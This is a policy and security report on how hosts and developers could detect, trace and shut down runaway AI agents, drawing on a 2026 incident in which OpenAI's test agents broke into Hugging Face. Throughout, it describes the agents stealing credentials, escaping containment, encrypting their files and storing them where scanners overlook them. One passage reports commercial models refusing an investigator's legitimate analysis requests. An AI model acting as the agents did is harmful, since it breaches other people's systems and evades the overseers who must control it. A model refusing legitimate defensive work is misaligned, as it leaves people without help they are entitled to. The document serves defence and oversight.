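The platforms that OpenAI's agents used in 2026 already had safeguards. Hosts scan uploads for malware, look for leaked passwords, keep customers' programs apart and limit free computing. They built most of these measures to protect users from bad files and themselves from hackers and unpaid bills. When a runaway agent does the same things as a criminal, these measures can hinder it too, but they are less likely to hinder it otherwise.

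### Malware and unsafe model files

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time a user saves a change (Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*). Antivirus programs work largely by comparing files with known malware. Cisco supplies an updated version of ClamAV adapted to AI files and scans every public file on the site.

When a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face displays a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. The warning helps people who might otherwise download the file, but an agent that had uploaded it for its own use could ignore the warning.

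Model files need another check because one common format, pickle, can contain code. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a computer follows to rebuild an object when somebody loads the file, and some instructions can import and run other software. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a scanner that reads the instructions without carrying them out, lists the software the file would import, and highlights anything suspicious. The company warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports as best it can.

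Two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI, also scan models on Hugging Face. The site's *Third-party scanner* explains that code in a weights file is not always malicious, so JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms. But in September 2025, Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* argued that people who download public models have "little to no protection" against malicious files.

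Even a site with several scanners can have gaps in its checks. *DITTO* (2026) describes a way of disguising imports that existing scanners had overlooked, and presents a new scanner that can detect it. In tests, the new scanner caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones, or about seven. Some of the malicious models used the trick the scanner was designed to catch, so it may do worse against other tricks. The paper also reports that 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 contained pickle models.

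The safetensors format avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions to carry out. Each file starts with a short index that gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. Loading the file just copies those numbers into memory. Other software that comes with a model can still be dangerous.

A malware scanner would therefore be no more likely to flag a closed model's stolen weights in this format than a public model's.

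Encrypted files are also hard to check because, without the key, their contents look like random data. A scanner can't determine whether a file contains a program, model weights or photos. The July agents had encrypted many of the files that HiddenLayer recovered, so a malware scan could reveal little about what was in them.

Hugging Face later deciphered most of the agents' encrypted files with the help of an open-weight AI model, but it did so during a major investigation in which it had also recovered some of the agents' logs. It could hardly do the same for every upload, and many people encrypt files for good reasons, such as protecting medical data.

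### Leaked tokens

Hugging Face also searches each upload for passwords and access tokens, using a program called TruffleHog. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, TruffleHog tries each one it finds with the service that issued it, and the company emails the uploader if it works. Users can turn these emails off.

In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports that Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, found 221,303 working credentials still exposed in 6,003 public datasets. These included 787 Hugging Face tokens, 237 of which allowed the holder to change repositories. Truffle Security sells protection against such leaks, but it checked every credential with the provider, so its count is more reliable than one based on text that merely looked like a password.

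In most of the cases the researchers could trace, someone had copied the Hugging Face token into a dataset along with other material from the internet. Only 63 tokens had come from their owners. Emailing the uploader does little about the rest, because the uploader usually can't cancel someone else's token and may not know whose it is.

Hugging Face automatically cancels its own tokens when they appear in a public repository or bucket, but only for organisations on its Enterprise plan. The 14 tokens that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset on 10 July still worked, so Hugging Face had evidently not cancelled them.

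Anyone who finds a leaked token can now have it cancelled, even if it belongs to someone else. GitHub (2026) extended its cancellation service in March to cover several more types of token, and Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes a similar service. Both accept many tokens at once, which suits researchers who find thousands. The services are a sensible improvement, but they work only if an honest person reports the token before an agent or a thief uses it.

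GitHub also forwards some of the tokens it finds to the companies that issued them. The response depends on the company. For example, GitHub (2024) announced that the cloud provider Volcengine would email the customer but leave the token working.

Hosts can limit the damage by letting users create tokens with fewer permissions. A fine-grained Hugging Face token might let a program read one model and do nothing else. The company recommends these tokens for production work. It added ready-made settings for them on 14 July 2026 (Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets*), the day after it shut out the agents, though it had presumably started work on the feature earlier.

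Hugging Face has been slow to retire its older, broader tokens. In 2024, somebody gained access to Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that hosts apps, and may have obtained some of its users' secrets, according to SecurityWeek. The company then planned to retire the broad tokens "in the near future", once the fine-grained ones could do everything they did (The Stack's *Hugging Face left with split lip after someone punches way into Spaces*). It still offers them, according to its 2026 documentation. Organisations can refuse to accept them, but this option is off by default and available only on paid plans (Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*).

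Platforms can also make tokens expire quickly. Since June 2026, software that publishes models automatically has been able to get a temporary Hugging Face token for each run, so its owner doesn't have to store a permanent one (Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*). *Security model*, from PyPI, the main public library of Python software, warns that anyone who intercepts the credential behind such a system can use it until it expires.

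HiddenLayer found a temporary cloud credential from the July attack that was valid for a little over six hours. The agents put it in a public repository two to three hours after it was issued, which left at least three hours for anyone else to use it. The agents went from one Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours, so six hours is a long time relative to how fast they worked.

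### Keeping customers apart

Hosts such as Hugging Face and Modal run programs written by strangers. They usually put each customer's program in a container or virtual machine, which has its own files and limits what the program can reach on the underlying computer. Every interface that runs untrusted models and code has to be secure, and Hugging Face has "more interfaces than I can count" that do this, according to Martin Alderson, a commentator quoted by Willison (2026).

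In 2024, the security company Wiz showed that this separation could fail. Someone could upload a malicious model to Hugging Face and use it to break out of its container, according to The Stack. Wiz reported a similar weakness that year at Replicate, which also runs models for customers. Both companies fixed the flaws. The researchers' demonstrations showed that a customer with an ordinary account might be able to reach other customers' private models or data.

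Hugging Face's separation failed again in July 2026, when the agents uploaded datasets that made the company's own servers run the agents' commands. Only Hugging Face could fix this flaw in its platform.

At Modal, the weakness was in a customer's application. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that the customer had designed the application to run code from anyone on the internet, and that Modal's own isolation was not breached. OpenAI agrees, but relies partly on Modal's word.

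The customer's identity is not publicly known. The application was named after CyberGym, a security benchmark, but Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later attributed it to an unknown third party. That party had added the open entry point, which the original CyberGym software doesn't have.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also used exposed logins to get into four accounts on outside services. The services accepted the logins because they were valid, so the agents did not need a flaw in the platform or in a customer's program.

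If Modal is right, its isolation worked as intended, and the agents still attacked Hugging Face from the container. Isolation protects a host's other customers, but it does much less to protect the rest of the internet unless someone also restricts the container's outgoing connections. Modal offers these restrictions and recommends them, along with a login requirement, for anything its customers make public. It leaves the decision to the customer, who may have a legitimate reason to run a public service.

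### Free allowances, payment and identity

CAPTCHAs, card checks and caps on free use did not stop the PURPLEURCHIN miners from opening accounts in bulk. These measures are even less of an obstacle to one patient customer who stays within the cap.

Hosting platforms often check very little before opening a basic account. Educative's *How to get an access token for Hugging Face* mentions only a confirmed email address as a condition for creating tokens. Paying customers give the host more identifying information, since a card is linked to a billing name and a bank, but a working card doesn't prove that its owner is the one using it.

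Some services, including some GPU marketplaces, require payment in advance. Hugging Face's paying subscribers, for example, have to buy credit before they can exceed their daily GPU quota. Prepayment protects the host from unpaid bills like those PURPLEURCHIN left, but it also gives the host less financial reason to find out who the customer is.

A proper identity check would be a bigger obstacle. Every model failed the one in AISI's 2025 tests, although AISI expected models to improve. But the check applies only to whoever opens the account. Agents often work legitimately on accounts that people have opened for them, and OpenAI's agents in July mostly used other people's accounts. In those cases, an identity check could help the host work out whom to contact, but it would not stop the agent from logging in.

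Stronger logins have the same limitation. Hugging Face has introduced passkeys, which let users sign in with a fingerprint or security key instead of a password. Passkeys make logins harder to steal, but an agent with a valid access token doesn't need one.

### Watching for unusual activity

Hugging Face credits its monitoring, not a file scan, with revealing the July attack. A language model sorted through security alerts from different systems, and several alerts together pointed to a break-in (Hugging Face). Each of the agents' actions alone gave only a weak signal, and the few that mattered were hard to pick out from the thousands that failed.

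The security training organisation SANS recommends watching for automated accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human" (SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*). This is good advice for an internal system with a narrow job, such as processing datasets, but it is harder to apply to a model hub, where many customers run fast automated programs all day.

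Hugging Face invites AI agents to use its platform. Its documentation menu has a section for them, with a command-line tool and ready-made skills (Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*). In March 2026, it made its storage easier for agents to use by letting them attach it to a computer like an ordinary disk (Hugging Face). In June, it gave Enterprise customers accounts that belong to an organisation instead of a person, so that automated work continues when staff leave (Hugging Face). These features are useful to honest customers, so a host can't treat an account as suspicious just because a program is using it or because no employee seems to be attached to it.

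### Repairs after the July attack

Hugging Face closed the two routes that had let datasets run commands on its servers. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day, including weekends, when the July break-in began.

Forkast describes two further repairs. Hugging Face stopped the containers in its clusters from contacting the service that hands out temporary cloud credentials, and it gave an internal connection tool separate credentials for each cluster. These changes should make it harder for an intruder in one part of the company's systems to reach the others.

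Scanning for leaked tokens has also improved. Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, wrote code that lets TruffleHog search the site's storage buckets, according to Ayrey. Truffle Security has already used it to find what Ayrey calls "a vast quantity of new keys". Hugging Face recommends these buckets to agents, so TruffleHog can now search a place where agents are likely to keep files.

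Modal announced no changes to its platform in its statement, which is consistent with its view that the weakness was in a customer's application. It repeated the advice to customers about logins and outgoing connections.

Hugging Face's repairs suit the attack it suffered, and mostly make it harder to break in and move around. The company called the underlying weaknesses familiar and said a capable human could have found them. The repairs would do less about the relay apps in May or the datasets that agents used as storage, because apps and datasets are ordinary features of the site. Cancelling exposed tokens sooner would have helped, since the agents needed them to write to other people's accounts.

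### What a valid account can hide

These checks may find nothing if an agent only stores files. Its weights contain no malware, its notes are text, and its account is in good standing. A token scanner would detect a working password if the agent left one in a public file, as the July agents did. A spending limit would take effect if the agent used far more than its share. Otherwise, the account would look like that of a researcher backing up an experiment.

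The July agents were much more conspicuous, yet HiddenLayer says the two repositories it found were public throughout the campaign. A host that needs days to stop agents that are breaking into its servers would probably take far longer to notice one that is doing nothing wrong there.

Scanning a file can't reveal whether anyone allowed the agent to upload it. The agent's developer might know, but the host usually can't tell which developer to ask. The host could instead look for unusual account activity, such as a little-used token suddenly being used to write files from a new location. That could expose an agent on a stolen account, but it would be much less useful if the agent had used the same account from the beginning.

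### The case against stricter checks

The most obvious objection to checking everything more carefully is the amount of data. By October 2025, Hugging Face held more than 77 petabytes in over six million repositories, about half of them private (Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0*). But automatic scanning may be cheaper than that suggests. Ayrey says Truffle Security's search of 7.6 petabytes cost less than the largest monthly bill one stolen AI key could run up, which by his figures is at most $200,000.

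Dealing with the results is probably more expensive. If a check wrongly flagged 0.7% of six million repositories, people would have to review 42,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would also have to decide whether a large file of numbers belonged to its uploader, and there is often no quick way to tell.

Privacy is a stronger objection. Companies pay for private storage to keep unreleased models and customers' data confidential. They may accept automated malware scans, but not employees opening their files to work out what an agent is doing. Customers could respond by encrypting more, leaving the host with less information than before.

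Identity checks would mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. A student without a credit card, or a researcher in a country that payment companies don't serve, can use a free account today. Requiring documents from everyone would shut out some of these users, while a criminal could buy an account that had already passed the check. It would also create a collection of identity documents that hackers could steal.

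Strict automatic checks can obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face began investigating the July attack, it sent the agents' commands to commercial AI models for analysis. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The company said the incident was not an argument against safeguards. It is at most a weak one, because providers could approve known security teams in advance. But a host that introduced strict checks would need a similar way to let legitimate users through quickly.

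These objections are more convincing for storage than for computing power. Many people store models for ordinary reasons. Far fewer rent eight powerful GPUs for months, and they already pay enough that an identity check would add little to the cost. Focusing checks on those customers would not affect most students and researchers. But it would miss an agent that runs only its harness on a small machine and gets its answers from a hosted model, so companies that sell access to hosted models would need their own checks.

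## Who could find a runaway copy and shut it down?

Closing an account stops a runaway agent only if everything the agent needs is in that account. Otherwise, several organisations have to act, each on its own systems, and often an organisation can act only after someone else has told it where to look.

| Step | Who can do it | Where nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the copy | The developer and the hosts, each on their own machines | A quiet copy on private hardware |
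| Trace it to a model and an owner | The company that runs the model, from its logs | An open-weight model that the agent runs itself |
| Warn other hosts | Whoever finds the copy | Hosts that nobody thinks to contact |
| Delete its files | The hub or storage company | Files that other people have downloaded |
| Stop it running | The hardware's owner, or the model provider if the model is hosted | Hardware whose owner is unknown or unwilling |
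| Cancel its credentials | The account's owner or the service that issued them | Credentials that nobody knows it has |
| Confirm that nothing is left | Each organisation, for its own systems | The internet as a whole |

The police mostly work through these organisations. With a court order they can get a customer's records or seize a machine, but they have to know which company to ask, and that company may be in another country.

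### Noticing it

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best public test of these steps, although it was an easier test than a real escape would be, because the model was still on its developer's computers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the alert that started the company's response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

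OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought (the text a model writes while it reasons) would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents often described plainly what they were doing, but OpenAI is judging its own monitor in hindsight. The monitor also wouldn't help with a copy on somebody else's hardware, where the developer can't read the reasoning.

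Staff also have to decide when a warning is serious enough to act on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it. OpenAI is now writing a list of triggers for its own staff. The triggers include agents coordinating without permission or bypassing another company's security.

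### Tracing it to a model

Hugging Face's records of the attack didn't show whose agents carried it out. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is split between the victim and the company running the model. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the model behind them. The company has a log of every call, linked to an account, but can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm.

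In July, the two companies connected their halves of the evidence largely by luck, when OpenAI asked for the stolen credentials to be cancelled. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's internal software service and the same outside storage account. The companies made the connection themselves, although Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

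Chocron and colleagues propose a more dependable method. Someone with authority to investigate, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, for example an invented reference number in a support message. The agent's harness passes the text to the model, so the marker ends up in the provider's log. The investigator then gives the provider the marker and a narrow time window, and the provider searches for the matching session and account.

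A hostile operator could rewrite incoming text to remove odd strings, so the researchers also use markers based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone. Removing these also removes information the agent needs to do its work. In their experiments, the simple string markers identified nearly every agent whose operator wasn't trying to hide, and the markers based on meaning still worked when the operator was.

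The method depends on providers keeping logs and cooperating, and the investigator has to guess which providers to ask. In July, OpenAI would have had to search its internal research runs as well as its customers' accounts. More importantly for a runaway copy, the method doesn't cover agents that run a model on hardware their operator controls, because no provider has a log. An investigator would have to trace the machine instead, through its network address, its host and whoever pays the bill.

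A government that mistook a runaway agent for a foreign attack might retaliate against a country whose help it needed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

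### When hosted models refuse to help

Investigators increasingly need AI to read the evidence. Hugging Face used AI agents to work out the timeline of the July attack and list the credentials the attackers had touched. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's requests, so it did this work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

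Since OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards for the test, the attackers had fewer restrictions than the defenders.

This complicates the case for restricting open-weight models. Fewer capable open models would mean fewer for a runaway agent to copy, but without one, Hugging Face would have had to persuade a provider to make an exception in the middle of an emergency. Smaller companies may also lack the hardware to run such a model. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough for this kind of analysis. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself would run on four small desktop AI computers, which many companies could afford but would need to arrange in advance.

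### Warning others, then cleaning up

Hugging Face made the attack public three days after shutting the agents out. A public notice can reach companies that the victim would never have thought to contact. But it also reaches the attacker, so an investigator who hasn't yet found every copy may prefer to warn hosts privately.

Companies may also hesitate to share evidence that could be used against them. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, and that other states asked the company to preserve documents. OpenAI still published a long and often embarrassing report, and told the maker of its software service about the flaws the agents had exploited. A smaller company, less in the public eye, might have told only its lawyers.

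Deleting an agent's files too early can destroy evidence. OpenAI saved copies of the files from the outside storage account before removing them, and the copies contained the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two investigations. If the storage company had closed and wiped the account without saving the files, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

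Cancelling credentials is tedious because an intruder can collect so many. On 9 July, agents obtained one-year access passes to OpenAI's software service, and they later stole the key that the service used to sign such passes. An intruder with that key can make new passes, so the owner has to replace the key as well as cancel the existing passes.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it on 25 July, although it had overlooked one saved version. A hub or GPU company can't stop a model everywhere like this, because it can only remove the copies it hosts. The developer of an open-weight model can't stop it everywhere either.

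### How would anyone know that nothing is left?

An organisation can rebuild its own machines from scratch. OpenAI rebuilt the captured cluster, its database and its storage instead of trying to find every change the agents had made. This is expensive but much more reliable than a search, which can only find what the investigators think to look for.

Investigators can't wipe and rebuild the whole internet, so they would have to find every copy of a runaway agent. Suppose there are 20 copies on different hosts and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, they will find all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With 100 copies, the figure is below 1%. In practice, finding one copy might help expose the others, but investigators who had found 19 would have no sure way of knowing that a twentieth existed.

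*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies the same problem at the level of institutions, noting that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere in an open environment with many organisations' agents. The company that first deployed the agent may still be answerable for what its copies do, even though it no longer controls them.

### Could anyone remove a population that had spread?

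Air and colleagues think an agent that had left its original machines and begun to replicate would have "no single off switch". Many participants in the exercise that Smith and colleagues describe similarly thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as widely as the scenario assumed.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice. It covers only an AI that threatens humanity and has spread, or is about to spread, around the world. Vermeer takes this scenario partly from METR's 2024 work.

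The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, where they produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Vermeer doubts this would be viable.

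Shutting down the internet would do less damage, but he isn't sure that it would work. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve switched off their servers, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could keep its own list of addresses. Physically disconnecting the network would mean dealing with more than a thousand exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, plus satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

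Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs that would either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find and delete it. He considers this more promising than the others but highly speculative. People might have to give the second kind of program so much independence that they lose control of it too.

These are good reasons to avoid the emergency Vermeer describes, but his study is much less informative about a smaller one. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better when people know where the AI is. Hosting companies and the police would deal with a few hundred copies on rented servers, without needing to disconnect a whole continent.

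The main argument for optimism is that a large model needs hardware that few companies own. A copy of Kimi K3 needs a server with eight of NVIDIA's most powerful GPUs. Somebody bought that server and pays for its electricity, and anyone renting it has an account. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also treats computing power as the main point where governments could intervene. Its plans are for halting dangerous AI development, but a government that kept records of where the chips were could also use those records to look for runaway copies.

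Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or restricting what data centres do. They give a "low" rating to technology for monitoring consumer hardware and to chips that report their own location, meaning that neither has a working prototype. They published these ratings in July 2025, so some of the technology may have advanced since.

The strength of the argument about hardware depends on how large a model has to be to survive by itself. The argument is convincing for the largest models, but much less so for a 27-billion-parameter model, which can fit on a good gaming computer at 4 bits per weight. Air and colleagues expect replication to keep moving to cheaper machines. Even in a data centre, knowing who owns the hardware may not be enough, because thousands of customers legitimately run the same open models. A host would have to work out which copy of Qwen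 had no human running it, and could hardly shut them all down to be safe.

So removal looks feasible while the copies are few, large and in commercial data centres, but doubtful once there are many small copies on machines whose owners don't know about them. Early detection is therefore more valuable than any of the emergency measures.

### Duties to report

The new AI laws put nearly all their duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

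The definition leaves unclear whether a developer must report a model that copies itself to a hub and does nothing else. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. Without an injury, the closest fit is a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A host could report the copy, because SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but the law doesn't require it to.

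New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more explicit. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of their most advanced models and protect those models' weights until they publish or delete them. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model exfiltrating itself, within five days. These duties, too, apply to developers. A host may still have to tell customers or regulators about a break-in under ordinary data-protection law, but a copy stored in a valid account does not count as one.

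Members of the US Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none was law on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The main provisions Transformer describes concern developers. They might prevent an escape, but they wouldn't make anyone responsible for coordinating hosts after one.

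A report to a regulator also doesn't explain why a model misbehaved. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder reports that METR asks for access to staff, training data, the models and full records of the models' work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing basic facts sooner. Early publication would help hosts, which need account names and addresses long before they need an explanation of the model's behavior.

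### Making cloud companies identify their customers

The US Commerce Department made the most direct attempt to put a duty on hosts. On 29 January 2024, it proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and of the ultimate owners of those customers' companies (summarised in Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*). The aim was to stop foreign hackers from using American servers to attack US infrastructure.

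The rule seems never to have taken effect. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025. Two months later, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed it as proposed. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, from 2026, says that the final rule is still to come and would give providers a year to prepare. It also says that the department had added customer checks to its export licences for advanced AI chips by January 2026. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it has an interest in making such rules sound inevitable.

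Business groups opposed the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly and burdensome, and wanted the government to encourage good security practice instead. The concern about cost is reasonable, especially for small providers. The rule would also have done little about an agent using a stolen account or an American's account. But where it applied, it would have given investigators a name to start from, which is what they would lack most if a copy were running its own open-weight model.

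### Who is liable?

After the July attack, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control.

The difficulty is proving intent, because the Act mainly punishes people who deliberately access a computer without permission. Robert Morris wrote and released a program to enter other people's computers. The appeals court that upheld his conviction ruled that prosecutors had to prove he meant to gain access, but not that he meant to do damage. By contrast, OpenAI's staff had apparently meant to keep their agents off the internet. One commenter on Schneier's post thought the company's conduct looked more like recklessness, and that the law had a gap here.

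Prosecutors could point out that OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks earlier and let the tests continue. That strengthens the charge of recklessness but doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in. The agents did intend one, in the ordinary sense of the word, but a program can't be a defendant, and treating its plans as the company's would be a large step for a criminal court.

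A victim suing for negligence would have to show that the developer had been careless and had caused a loss, but not that anyone meant to break in. OpenAI's own report might make that easier. The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Neither the bill nor a negligence claim would help much against a copy whose owner nobody could identify. A person who deliberately released a self-copying agent to break into other people's computers would be much closer to Morris's position, and existing law would probably be enough to convict them.
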